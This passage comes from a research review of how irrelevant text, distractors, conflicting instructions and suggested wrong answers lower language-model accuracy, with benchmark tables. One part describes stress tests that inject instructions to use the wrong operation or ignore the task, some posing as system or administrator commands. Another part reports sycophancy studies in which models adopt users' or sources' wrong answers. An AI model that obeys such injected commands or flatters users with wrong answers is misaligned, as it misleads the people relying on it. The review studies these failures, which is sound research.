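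Every entry is a loss, but the losses vary widely. Based on average scores with essays, Llama's log-odds of success fell by about 0.8 on GSM8K, 1.0 on MMLU, 2.5 on HumanEval and 5.3 on VarSum. These figures are rough because averages over easy and hard items tend to understate a shift, but the spread is hard to reconcile with one common shift. The order of the tasks by size of loss also depended on the model. Spaces between evidence and question lowered Llama's GSM8K score by 7 points and Mistral's by 30.

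The three closed models generally did better. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still solved every VarSum problem. GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on GSM8K, while Gemini gained 6.2. For a Claude model, which the paper calls 3.5 in one place and 3.7 Sonnet in another, the reported VarSum and HumanEval results are identical at every length. One row is probably a copying error, so neither is safe to use. The same model's MMLU score fell from 82.2% to 14.6%. Random guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model probably often failed to give a usable answer rather than choosing a wrong one. Du and colleagues ran each experiment once and report only averages, so their results show which tasks were affected but not which questions.

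Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes the conclusion that length alone harms performance. Masking text leaves a large jump in position numbers that never occurs in training, and this jump may be the cause. Liu hid a four-digit code in up to 32,000 tokens of neutral text (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) and asked Qwen2.5-1.5B to recall it. Accuracy was 96 to 99% with the neutral text visible, but 48 to 54% with it masked.

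Long inputs gave worse results on MMLU than on code recall, which takes no reasoning. The same small model scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text, 53.9% with the text masked and 36.0% with blank spaces. Spaces lowered the score by far the most, although Du and colleagues had chosen them as the least distracting filler. A page of spaces may be as unusual an input as a page of random letters. The evidence that length by itself impairs reasoning is therefore weaker than the 2025 experiments suggested, though Liu tested visible filler on MMLU only up to 4,000 tokens.

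Stronger models show smaller declines. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) describes a test on ARC-AGI puzzles in which the researchers lengthened the prompt with other puzzles, with ten runs per condition. As the prompt grew from 99,000 to 791,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 lost 2.2 points and GPT-5.4 lost 3.6. When the added puzzles came with solutions, these two models and Claude Opus 5 each lost between 1.6 and 2.2 points as the prompt grew from 251,000 to 733,000 tokens. None of these declines is statistically significant, but scores fell in all five comparisons. The test could not detect any damage done in the first 99,000 tokens, because even the shortest prompts were that long.

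Wider surveys find larger declines, but their comparisons are less controlled. *ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models on inputs of 8,000 to 1 million tokens. It reports that performance fell gradually in most models up to 128,000 tokens and that models differed greatly beyond that. In *CL-bench* (2026), where models must learn from material in the prompt, most models solved about 25 to 35% of tasks with up to 4,000 tokens of context and 5 to 10% with more than 32,000. Tasks with longer material may also be harder for other reasons, so length may explain only part of this drop.

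### Several problems in one query

A long context can also consist of the model's own work. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) put several unrelated problems from the American competition AIME into one query and scored only the last. All five open models they tested, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, became less accurate on the last problem when others came before it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 held up better, but cost limited their tests to queries with either one or four problems.

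The researchers attribute the loss to attention dilution. While three of the open models worked on the last of four problems, their middle and late layers gave 10 to 16.5% of their attention to the earlier problems and solutions, so that material still entered the computation. To show that this attention caused the errors, the researchers would have had to block it and see whether accuracy recovered. The earlier solutions may also contain mistakes, and self-conditioning on those mistakes is a separate effect from length.

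The paired condition of Rodionov and colleagues points to yet another cause. On IMOAnswerBench, the first of two problems suffered too. The table shows how many points each model lost compared with its accuracy on problems alone:

| Model | Loss on the first of two | Loss on the second of two |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 7.7 | 16.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10.0 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.5 | 17.0 |
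| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6.8 | 12.8 |

If a model solves two problems in order, the only extra text in its context during the first is the short statement of the second. Gemini 3 Flash still lost 14.5 points on the first problem, compared with 2.5 points after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare. A second task seems to change how the model divides its effort, regardless of input length.

Difficulty also matters when a model receives several questions at once. *REST* (Pan, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models this way, rotating the questions so that each appeared in every position. DeepSeek-R1 scored 96.2% on GSM8K whether it received the questions one at a time or in groups of three to twelve. On the 2024 AIME problems, its score fell from 81.7% to 52.5% when the questions came in groups of two to five. If grouping had lowered the log-odds of a correct answer equally on both tests, by the roughly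 1.4 needed to produce the AIME loss, the GSM8K score would have fallen to about 86%. Reduced checking would explain the difference better, since the model's first answer to an easy problem is usually right.

Part of the AIME loss has a simpler cause, however. DeepSeek-R1 often skipped the later questions, and some weaker models used up their output on the first. Models that used fewer tokens on the first question did better overall, so shorter reasoning can help when questions share a token limit.

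### Attempts to repair the damage

Du and colleagues tried a two-step remedy in which the model first copies the relevant evidence out of the long input, then answers from a new, short prompt that contains only the copy. With about 26,000 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral's score on GSM8K from 35.5% to 66.7%. The method also raised the score without filler, from 70.6% to 76.2%, so some of the gain is unrelated to length. On two sets of document questions, GPT-4o gained between 0 and 4 points. The method depends on the model finding everything relevant, since the second prompt leaves out whatever the first step missed.

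In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) had agents using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol summarize their work whenever the context reached a set limit, then continue from the summary. Across six sets of tasks, accuracy was between 3.7 points lower and 5.6 points higher than when the agents kept the whole history. If long histories seriously impaired these models, shorter ones should have helped more consistently. But summaries lose information, which could hide the benefit of a shorter context, and some histories were already short. On one programming test, half of the runs without summaries never exceeded 32,000 tokens with Opus 4.5 or 18,000 with GPT 5.6 Sol.

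The gains were larger, up to 40 points for Opus 4.5, when the model could search a long document with software tools instead of receiving all of it. Some of these documents were longer than the 200,000 tokens Opus 4.5 can accept, so the gains don't measure only the harm caused by length.

Another approach is to make the model reason for longer, which Rodionov and colleagues tried with a prompt that demands maximum effort and forbids shortcuts. When the problems followed the plays, this prompt raised accuracy on IMOAnswerBench from 67.0% to 70.9% for Gemma 4 31B and from 67.8% to 70.5% for Qwen3.5-27B, but lowered it from 64.0% to 61.8% for gpt-oss-120b. The plays shortened the models' reasoning by about the same proportion as before. With the prompt, gpt-oss-120b wrote about 14% more both with and without the plays, so the plays still cut its reasoning by half. Qwen3.5-27B became more accurate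 while writing slightly less.

Allowing models more reasoning has had mixed results. *CL-bench* reports that higher reasoning effort helped more models on long contexts than on short ones. In *LEAPS* (2026), which tests pattern learning and tracking in long inputs, models sometimes did better with a budget of 16,000 reasoning tokens than with 8,000, but a larger budget brought no further gain.

Fine-tuning gives the clearest test of whether shorter reasoning causes the loss. Rodionov and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Olmo-3-7B on examples with up to 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text or conversation before the problem. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, with the average number of reasoning tokens in parentheses.

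| Context | Before the extra training | After the extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 94.5 (2,671) | 96.1 (2,869) |
| 16,000 tokens of conversation | 92.2 (1,781) | 94.5 (2,674) |
| 32,000 tokens of conversation | 89.1 (1,611) | 89.8 (2,606) |
| 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare | 91.4 (1,908) | 93.8 (2,806) |

The training almost restored the length of the traces, even with twice as much added text as in the training examples, but accuracy did not recover. Before the training, adding 32,000 tokens of conversation lowered the model's score by 5.4 points compared with the problem alone. After the training, it lowered the score by 6.3 points. This is one small model on a test where it scores close to the maximum, so the difference of about one point means little. But if the missing tokens had been the main cause of the loss, restoring them should have removed most of it. The added text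 must also make the reasoning less effective, as it did with the forced checks in Gemma.

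## Distracting facts and conflicting instructions

A model can work a distracting fact into an equation, which it can't do with a line of Shakespeare. To study how this happens, Yang and colleagues generated word problems for a benchmark called GSM-DC. One of the simplest gives three facts: the Arts Campus has 3 T&T supermarkets, the Science Park has one more Zion Market than the Arts Campus has T&T supermarkets, and the Engineering Campus has as many Zion Markets as T&T supermarkets. The question is how many Zion Markets the Science Park has. The answer is 4, and the third fact isn't needed to find it.

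A model could go wrong here in at least two ways. It might try to use the third fact, in which case the distractor has misled it about this particular problem. Or it might leave that fact out and still get 3 + 1 wrong, in which case the distractor's presence has disrupted a step that doesn't involve it, and the same disruption could affect any problem.

### Choosing the path and doing the arithmetic

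GSM-DC can separate the two errors because every problem starts as a graph. Each node is a quantity, and an arrow from one node to another means the second depends on the first. A program picks out the chain of nodes that leads to the answer and attaches extra nodes as distractors. Arrows can run from the chain to a distractor but never back, so adding distractors doesn't change the answer. The program then turns the arrows into sentences and shuffles them. To keep the numbers small, it replaces each result with its remainder after division by 5, so 4 × 4 gives 1.

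A second program scores the model's working. Path accuracy is the share of solutions that use exactly the required quantities, and step accuracy is the share that also get every equation right. The difference between the two is the share of solutions that use the right quantities but combine them wrongly.

The most direct evidence on such errors comes from LLaMA-3.2-1B, a very small model that the researchers trained further on 30,000 generated problems. They compared three versions of the model on test problems with distractors and up to 15 steps. The figures are percentages.

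| Problems used in training | Path accuracy | Step accuracy | Share of right-path solutions with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without distractors | 41.3 | 35.9 | 13 |
| With and without distractors | 71.2 | 70.0 | 2 |
| With distractors | 74.7 | 73.2 | 2 |

The first version had a step accuracy of 82.0% on test problems without distractors. With distractors, it left the right path about 59% of the time and made a wrong step on the right path about 5% of the time. The distractors therefore did harm mainly by leading it to calculate the wrong things.

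The wrong steps are fewer, but they are better evidence on whether the impairment is general. If a distractor only misled the model about which quantities to use, a model that had picked the right ones should calculate as well as usual. Yang and colleagues conclude that irrelevant facts disturb the arithmetic too. The new mistakes that gpt-5.4 made after random letters support this, since most of those on MMLU-Pro were wrong calculations. But the evidence from GSM-DC is weak. It comes from comparing models with different training, and the paper doesn't give the first version's path accuracy on problems without distractors, so that version may have been worse at arithmetic anyway. On problems with 16 or more steps, path and step accuracy were almost equal in all three versions, so nearly every failure there began with the wrong path.

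Training on problems with many distractors also prevented most of the loss. After it, the model's step accuracy was 78.0% with distractors and 82.3% without. The model had learned to leave out irrelevant facts without becoming less accurate on problems that had none, at least when the problems used the same sentence patterns as its training data.

### More distractors and longer solutions

Yang and colleagues also tested six models that had not received this extra training, using problems with 1 to 15 distractors and two to five steps, with 100 problems per condition. On the five-step problems, going from 1 distractor to 15 lowered Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy from 43% to 19% and GPT-4.1's from 26% to 2%. The final answers were correct more often than these scores, because a model that works out an unnecessary quantity fails on step accuracy even if its answer is right.

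The researchers describe the growth of error with a power law,

error rate ∝ m^δ,

where m is the number of distractors and a larger δ means a steeper rise. For Grok-3-Beta they report a δ of about 0.11 on two-step problems and 0.49 on five-step problems, and conclude that longer solutions are more vulnerable. The second value doesn't fit their own results. It would multiply the error rate by 3.8 between 1 and 15 distractors, whereas Grok's error rate rose from 57% to 81%, a factor of 1.4, which corresponds to a δ of about 0.13.

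Even if the rise is steeper in longer solutions, as the researchers report, the cause could still be an equal loss on every step.

### A small share of misleading passages

Adding distractors usually makes the input longer, and length alone can hurt performance. *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) kept the length fixed and varied only the mix of easy and hard distractors. Each input contained one passage with the answer to a factual question, and distractors filled the rest. The easy distractors repeated sentences such as "The grass is green." The hard ones came from searching Wikipedia for the question's own words and were on topic but did not contain the answer.

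The researchers define the drop ratio as the share of the total loss that has already occurred when 10% of the filler is hard:

drop ratio = (accuracy at 0% − accuracy at 10%) / (accuracy at 0% − accuracy at 100%).

If each hard passage did equal damage, the ratio would be 0.1. The table gives results for inputs of 128,000 tokens on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine. Each accuracy is based on 200 questions.

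| Model | No hard passages | 10% hard | 100% hard | Drop ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 55.5 | 29.0 | 23.0 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0 | 45.5 | 32.5 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.0 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 91.5 | 84.5 | 77.5 | 0.50 |

The paper's main example is a ratio of 0.58, meaning that 58% of the lost accuracy came from the first tenth of the hard passages. The paper attributes this ratio to Qwen2.5-7B, but the accuracies show that it belongs to Llama-3.1-8B. The largest model lost far less accuracy overall, and its ratio ranged from 0.22 to 0.67 across four sets of questions.

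Gao and colleagues explain the early drop by competition for attention, since a passage that attracts more of it leaves less for the passage with the answer. If p is the share of hard filler, then approximately

attention on the right passage = 1 / (1 + (1 − p) × a + p × b),

where a is the combined pull of the filler if all of it is easy and b is its pull if all of it is hard, both relative to the right passage. The researchers measured these pulls in the small group of attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that fetch information from the context. A hard passage pulled about 340 times as strongly as an easy one. Making a tenth of the filler hard therefore raises its total pull about 35-fold, and making the rest hard raises it only another tenfold.

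This explains the direction of the curve better than its size. According to the formula, about 97% of the loss in attention should occur in the first tenth, but only 58% of Llama's loss in accuracy occurred there. The researchers also tried sharpening the model's attention while it was running, which should have favored the right passage. Accuracy fell instead, perhaps because the model hadn't been trained with that setting.

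The curve might also have a simpler explanation. Perhaps only some questions have a tempting wrong answer in the related passages. The model would start missing those questions soon after such passages appear, and further passages would have little effect because few vulnerable questions would be left. Llama's 62% accuracy when all the filler was hard fits this explanation. Success rates on individual questions could show which of the two explanations is right, but the paper reports averages.

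The "first drop" is also larger than it sounds, because a tenth of a 128,000-token input is about 100 passages. With about ten hard passages in the input, Llama's accuracy was still 85.5%. In 4,000-token inputs, where a tenth is only about three passages, accuracy did not drop early.

The researchers shortened inputs from 131,000 to 47,000 tokens, either by removing some of the misleading passages or by removing random ones. Accuracy rose by almost the same amount in both cases, so most of the gain came from the shorter input. Removing misleading passages became clearly better only when almost none of them were left.

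### Which tasks lose most

The tests described so far used arithmetic or factual questions. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) built a broader test called NoisyBench from 11 existing datasets. It covers reasoning problems, questions about documents, tests of a model's values and biases, and customer service tasks in which the model uses tools. Seven reasoning models answered each item in four settings: alone, with a random document, with an unrelated conversation between a user and a chatbot, and with a distractor that another model had written for that question. The researchers removed the items where the added text might have helped, about 2.7% of them.

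The next table gives the average score of the seven models, in percent.

| Test | Alone | Random document | Random conversation | Tailored distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musique (combining several documents) | 77 | 68 | 67 | 37 |
| MultiHop-RAG (combining several documents) | 75 | 67 | 68 | 40 |
| SealQA (search questions) | 56 | 50 | 51 | 42 |
| BBEH-Mini (mixed reasoning) | 45 | 40 | 39 | 28 |
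| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 73 | 63 | 63 | 59 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 70 | 58 | 61 | 62 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 89 | 79 | 82 | 60 |
| Self-awareness | 89 | 77 | 66 | 75 |
| Survival instinct | 77 | 63 | 56 | 65 |
| TauBench, retail customers | 55 | 44 | 34 | 21 |
| TauBench, airline customers | 48 | 38 | 37 | 38 |

The added text lowered every average. In the 231 comparisons behind the table (seven models, eleven tests and three kinds of noise), no model scored higher with the added text, and four comparisons were ties at 100%. This is good evidence that these additions hurt models on most kinds of task. Random letters, by contrast, raised some averages and lowered others.

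The losses were far from equal, though. Tailored distractors did the most harm on tasks that required combining documents or serving retail customers, while an unrelated conversation did the most harm on the tests of self-awareness and survival instinct. On GPQA-Diamond, a random document did more harm than a tailored distractor. No single ranking of tasks by robustness would predict the losses in all three columns.

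Models also differ in which tasks distractors harm most. With tailored distractors, Gemini-2.5-Pro fell from 84.0% to 33.0% on MultiHop-RAG, while gpt-oss-120b fell only from 77.0% to 72.4%. On the mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 76.0% to 41.4%, while Gemini fell only from 87.7% to 83.2%.

The paper's largest reported loss, 80%, comes from its weakest model and depends on which average is used. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, tailored distractors lowered the harmonic mean of the 11 scores from 32.4 to 6.3. A harmonic mean gives great weight to the lowest value, and this model's score on the retail tasks fell from 10.2% to 0.8%. The model's ordinary average fell by 45%. Tailored distractors lowered the harmonic means of the other six models by 30 to 44%.

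Lee and colleagues also write that random text is enough to undermine a model's alignment, meaning its adherence to the values its developers intended, but the BBQ scores they cite as examples come from tests with tailored distractors. In those tests, Gemini-2.5-Pro fell from 94.0% to 60.5% and DeepSeek-R1 from 93.0% to 33.7%. A random document lowered the two models' scores by only 4 and 6 points.

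#### Longer reasoning

Models tended to reason less when the added text was unrelated to the question, and their accuracy fell. But when Lee and colleagues sorted pairs of question and added text into five groups by similarity, they found that models wrote more reasoning tokens as similarity rose, and also answered less accurately. Longer distractors did not lead to longer output, so the extra reasoning probably went into deciding whether the similar text mattered.

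The researchers conclude that more reasoning often makes a model less accurate in noisy contexts. Long reasoning traces and wrong answers occur together in their data, but a confusing distractor could cause both. To show that the extra reasoning does harm, a tester would have to keep the distractor the same and change only the amount of reasoning.

The evidence that additional steps can hurt performance is clearer when a model works as an agent. Tools such as a document search and a calculator raised the models' scores on clean inputs, but with any of the three kinds of noise, the models scored lower with the tools than with plain reasoning. The researchers suggest that agents treat what they find in the context as reliable and carry mistakes from one step into the next.

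Training on noisy examples had helped in GSM-DC, but here supervised fine-tuning on them lowered the average score in eight of nine combinations of model and noise. Rewarding the model for picking out the useful part of the context worked better. With tailored distractors, this raised the harmonic mean from 24.6 to 33.4 for Qwen3-4B, but only from 41.6 to 44.4 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Training on examples may have failed here because the 11 tests are much more varied than GSM-DC's generated arithmetic problems.

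### An economics exam for 38 models

Irrelevant passages still impair newer and larger models when the problems are hard. Akimitsu (2026) wrote 60 graduate microeconomics problems for *Wrong and More Confident* and made two versions of each, one with an irrelevant passage, typically about 37 words long, and one without. The 38 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, answered each version ten times, and in five of those runs the prompt asked for a full explanation. Accuracy averaged 58.7% without the passage and was 12.3 points lower with it. It fell for 37 of the 38 models, and the exception, Claude Sonnet 4, gained only 0.2 points.

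This looks like a general impairment when the results are compared across models, but not when they are compared across problems. When Akimitsu allowed for differences between problems, the standard error of the average loss was 2.6 points. For 60 problems, this implies that the losses on single problems had a standard deviation of about 20 points, so the models must have lost much more than the average on some problems and little or nothing on others.

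Each of these losses is an average over 38 models. If every model had failed on a different set of problems, the differences between problems would mostly have averaged out, so many models must have failed on the same ones. Random letters, by contrast, affected almost unrelated sets of questions in different models. The likely reason is that each problem had its own passage, and a passage that leads one model to use the wrong method may well do the same to another. With only one passage per problem, the experiment can't show whether a problem is fragile or its passage is unusually misleading.

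The errors seem to begin early in the solution. A microeconomics problem often depends on a first judgment, such as whether a budget limit matters, and the arithmetic follows from it. When the models had to explain their answers, the passage reduced the share of explanations with correct reasoning from 57.9% to 45.9%. But the final answer followed from the stated reasoning almost as often with the passage (84.6%) as without it (85.9%). Like most of the errors in GSM-DC, these came mainly from choosing the wrong reasoning path.

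Reasoning did not protect the models. Those that reason by default lost 11.4 points, those that can reason but did not do so here lost 12.8, and those without a reasoning mode lost 13.9. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The passage didn't change the average number of reasoning tokens. But in the experiments with random letters, even a little reasoning had prevented many failures. Reasoning may not have helped here because checking the arithmetic doesn't help a model that has chosen the wrong method.

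The loss was greatest on problems that the models themselves had rated as easy. It was 17.6 points in the quarter rated easiest and 6.1 in the quarter rated hardest. Part of this difference is a floor effect, because accuracy can't fall when a model never solves a problem even without the passage. This was true of 42% of model-problem pairs in the hardest quarter and 14% in the easiest. Among pairs where the model solved the problem at least half the time without the passage, the link between the loss and rated difficulty was half as strong and no longer statistically significant.

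A distractor can cause errors without being tailored to the problem. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (2025), the CatAttack paper, Rajeev and colleagues report that one irrelevant remark, that cats sleep most of their lives, more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer to mathematics problems. They tested reasoning models from early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1. The remark doesn't support any particular wrong answer, so it can't work by giving a false clue. But the higher overall error rate could still come from large drops in accuracy on a minority of problems.

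### Conflicting instructions and other disturbances

Golsefid applied seven kinds of disturbance, each at five levels, to the same 100 grade-school problems, which lets us check whether a model that withstands one kind also withstands the others. A language model generated 5,673 altered versions of the problems, and 4,473 of them passed automatic checks. At higher levels, irrelevant sentences are more numerous and harder to tell from the real problem. Conflicting instructions start with a mild suggestion, then progress to a hint to use the wrong operation, an order to ignore the task, and finally commands presented as coming from the system or an administrator.

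The Collapse Point is the lowest level at which a model's accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on the unaltered problems:

Collapse Point = the smallest k for which accuracy at level k < 0.8 × normal accuracy.

The limit is 78.4% for o4-mini, which normally solved 98.0% of the problems, and 57.8% for phi4-mini, a small model that normally solved 72.3%. A dash means that accuracy stayed above the limit at all five levels.

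| Kind of disturbance | o4-mini | gemini-2.5-flash | gpt-4o-mini | phi4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | – | – | – | – |
| Typing errors and similar noise | – | – | – | 2 |
| Changed formatting | – | – | – | – |
| Irrelevant sentences | – | – | 1 | – |
| Padding on the same topic | – | – | 3 | – |
| Conflicting instructions | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Question made unanswerable | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

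The same level can be more severe for one kind of bad input than for another, so the fair comparison is between models within a row. If each model had a single general resistance to bad input, the models would rank in about the same order in every row. But gpt-4o-mini lost much of its accuracy with irrelevant sentences and padding and withstood typing errors, while phi4-mini did the opposite. Golsefid also reports accuracy weighted toward the more heavily altered problems. By this measure, gpt-4o-mini scored 85.3% with typing errors and phi4-mini scored 47.2%. With padding, phi4-mini scored higher, 77.6% to 64.8%, although it was the weaker model on the original problems.

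Failure therefore depended on the kind of disturbance. It need not also have depended on the problem, because padding could lower a model's accuracy equally on all 100 problems while typing errors lowered it on none. Golsefid reports results by kind and level of disturbance rather than by original problem, so the results can't rule out either uniform or problem-specific failure within a kind.

The last row of the table covers questions that were changed so that they have no answer, and the right response is to say so. When information was missing, all four models did this in 92 to 95% of cases. When the problem rested on an impossible premise, the three larger models did so in only 7 to 8% of cases and phi4-mini in 47%. The larger models mostly did the arithmetic and gave a number.

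Conflicting instructions were the only added material that made accuracy collapse in all four models, but they may not impair reasoning at all. A model that follows an instruction to use the wrong operation can carry out that operation perfectly. Its answer is wrong because it has solved a different task, and the same instruction could cause the same error on every problem where it applies. The test scores only the final number, so it counts both following the wrong instruction and making a reasoning error as failures.

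## Wrong answers suggested to the model

If a prompt says that a professor chose answer B, and B is wrong, a tester would expect the model to do worse only on that question and all its new mistakes to be B. How strongly the same suggestion affects different questions is harder to predict, as is whether a model that accepts it also does worse on other questions.

In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, published in October 2026, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues measured the effect in three small reasoning models (Qwen 3.5 2B, Gemma 4 E2B and SmolLM3 3B). For each model, they chose 800 four-option questions from MMLU and one option per question as the target, whether or not it was right. They picked the targets so that the model's chance of choosing them without a hint ranged evenly from 0 to 100%. The model then answered each question without a hint and after a sentence such as "A professor thinks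 the answer is (B). What do you think?" Two other versions of the hint replaced the professor with "my friend" or "my dog". SmolLM3 answered each question 200 times per condition, while Qwen and Gemma each answered 500 times, giving 1.6 million answers for each of those two models.

### The exponential tilt

The hints changed the answers in a regular way, which the researchers call an exponential tilt. The tilt multiplies the probability a model gave the suggested answer without the hint by e^Δ, then rescales all four probabilities to add up to 1. This raises the log-odds of the suggested answer by Δ and leaves the proportions among the other three options unchanged. With a separate Δ for each question and source, the tilt accounted for 95 to 99% of the change in the answers, depending on the model.

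Δ averaged 2.4 in Qwen and 2.1 in Gemma when the hint came from the dog, and 3.9 and 3.4 when it came from the professor. The friend had nearly the same effect as the dog. Average Δ was roughly the same whether the model chose the target 10% or 90% of the time without the hint.

Suppose that Qwen answers two questions and the hint names a wrong option each time. Qwen is confident about the first question, with a 97% chance of the right answer and 1% for each wrong one. It is uncertain about the second, with a 50% chance of the right answer, 30% for the option in the hint and 10% for each of the others. The dog's hint multiplies the odds of the suggested answer by about 11, and the professor's by about 47:

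| Question | Hint | Right answer | Suggested wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | None | 97% | 1% |
| Confident | Dog | 88% | 10% |
| Confident | Professor | 66% | 32% |
| Uncertain | None | 50% | 30% |
| Uncertain | Dog | 12% | 83% |
| Uncertain | Professor | 3% | 95% |

The dog's hint lowers Qwen's accuracy by 9 points on the first question and 38 on the second. If Qwen always gave its most likely answer, it would still answer the first question correctly after either hint, but it would get the second wrong with either one. The figures for the first question, on which Qwen is more confident, are less certain because shifts are hard to measure for options that the model rarely chooses.

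Like a common shift, the hint has an average effect on the log-odds that doesn't depend on how likely the answer was before the hint. But it favors the answer named in the prompt, so it raises accuracy when that answer is right. As with a common shift, the model's answer changes mostly on questions where it was uncertain, so these changes are not evidence that the hint disrupted the reasoning those questions need.

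### Susceptible questions

The shifts varied widely between questions. Under the dog's hint, their standard deviation was 1.2 in Qwen and 1.4 in Gemma, though part of that variation is sampling noise. If Qwen's shifts follow a bell curve, about two thirds of them lie between 1.2 and 3.6, so for those questions the hint multiplied the odds by 3 to 37.

Much of this variation belongs to the question and the suggested option, whoever makes the suggestion. The shifts caused by the dog and the friend had a correlation of 0.86 in Qwen, 0.89 in Gemma and 0.78 in SmolLM3. The researchers used separate baseline answers for the two sources, so shared noise did not inflate these figures. They describe the shift as

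Δ = α + η,

where α is the strength of the source and η is the susceptibility of the question with that target. To test the formula, they withheld a model's answers to one source on a question and predicted them from its answers to the other two. The prediction error was between a third and a quarter of the error from using the source's strength alone.

Uncertainty alone doesn't explain why a model is more susceptible to wrong suggestions on some questions than on others. In a further test on Qwen, the researchers grouped questions with similar starting probabilities and selected the 20% that the friend's hint had shifted most. They then attributed the same wrong answers to "a malicious actor trying to mislead you". This raised the probability of the wrong answer by 19.1 points on the selected questions, compared with an expected 5.9 points for a random selection. Knowing which questions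 are susceptible to one source therefore helps somewhat in predicting the effect of another. Each model had its own set of questions, so the study can't show whether different models are susceptible on the same ones.

### Unreliable sources

A hint should carry more weight when its source is more reliable. Suppose that a source is right with probability r and otherwise names one of the three wrong options at random. If B is right, the source names B with probability r. If another option is right, it names B with probability (1 − r)/3. By Bayes' rule, the source's choice of B should change the log-odds of B by

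log(3r / (1 − r)).

This is zero at r = 25%, when the source is only guessing, and negative below that. Guo and colleagues added such a description of the source to the prompt for 200 questions per model. The table compares the average shifts with the formula's values.

| Stated accuracy of the source | Shift by Bayes' rule | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Rules the answer out | +2.0 | +1.7 |
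| 5% | −1.8 | +2.5 | +1.5 |
| 25% | 0 | +2.7 | +1.6 |
| 50% | +1.1 | +2.9 | +1.6 |
| 95% | +4.0 | +4.0 | +1.9 |

Qwen's shift is about the right size for a source with 95% accuracy. But even a source that is never right moved both models strongly toward its answer. When the hint said the professor thought the answer was not B, the log-odds of B fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. A low accuracy figure did not move either model away from the source's answer.

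Even the malicious actor's suggestions raised the log-odds of the target by about 0.44 on average in both models, though they lowered the log-odds on some questions. In another test, the researchers put the hint in a mock web page excerpt and warned the model not to rely on it. The warning reduced the shift by 1 to 2 units, but a shift of 1.0 to 2.1 units remained.

Training may explain why unreliable sources have so much influence. The researchers trained a tiny model on artificial questions and rewarded it for choosing the suggested answer, whatever the source. Afterwards, even a source that carried no information substantially shifted the model's answers. However, the researchers chose to analyze the stage of training when the results most resembled those of the real models, so the experiment shows only that such training can produce the pattern.

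### Larger and newer models

Guo and colleagues needed so many answers that they tested only models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, and they leave open whether larger models follow the same formula. Much stronger models do accept wrong suggestions. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) studies sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree too readily with its user, in two Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and two versions of GPT-5.6, Luna and Terra. The researchers took MMLU-Pro questions that each model answered correctly and suggested the wrong option that another model had picked as most plausible.

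Suggestions attributed to experts, reference works and lookup tools changed the models' answers more often than the user's opinion did, and a source's influence grew with its stated accuracy. When the user and a more credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly followed the source. The user's opinion had about the same effect whether the prompt said the user would see the answer or only a private grader would. These models therefore seem to treat a suggestion largely as evidence about the answer, and to give it too much weight.

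Models differ greatly in how much weight they give to suggestions. In a further comparison, half the suggestions were wrong answers to questions the model had got right, and half were correct answers to questions it had got wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of suggestions from the user and 27% of those from a credible source, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Opus 5 must therefore have rejected at least 46% of the valid corrections from credible sources. Prompts that warned the models against sycophancy also made them less likely to follow credible sources.

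A model's tendency to follow suggestions appears largely separate from its reasoning ability. In two older open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, Shapira and colleagues zeroed 1,000 weights that supported agreement with the user's wrong answers. The models then followed suggestions from users, experts and tools less often, including when the suggestions were right, but scored about as well as before on tests of reading, factual knowledge and programming. A wrong answer that comes from a suggestion is therefore weak evidence that the context has impaired the model's reasoning.

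These experiments can't confirm the exponential tilt in newer models, because the four recent models replied with a single letter and the researchers report how often the models changed their answers, not the shift in log-odds. There is some evidence that susceptibility depends partly on the question in these models too. For the same question and wrong answer, adoption when the answer was suggested with the question had a correlation of 0.49 with adoption when it was suggested in a later challenge. Differences in the models' confidence could explain some of this correlation.

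*Check My Work?* (2025) reports that user suggestions barely changed the probability of answers that were already very likely or very unlikely, as the tilt would predict. It also reports that more capable models were less prone to follow suggestions, but *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) found only a weak link between ability and resistance to suggestions. The most damaging suggestions in the 2026 paper came with a wrong justification written by another model. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus were among the best models without suggestions but were highly vulnerable to these justifications, while Gemini 3 Flash was harmed the least.

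### Whether the wrong answer persists

In a conversation, a user who suggests a wrong answer often also objects to the model's own. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, tested the two separately. Qwen2.5-7B first answered 200 trivia questions, 119 of them correctly, and then received one of several follow-up messages:

| Follow-up message | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right |
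|---|---|---|
| Request to answer again | 5 | 0 |
| "I think that's wrong", with no other answer | 71 | 12 |
| A plausible wrong answer | 77 | 1 |
| The correct answer | 10 | 57 |

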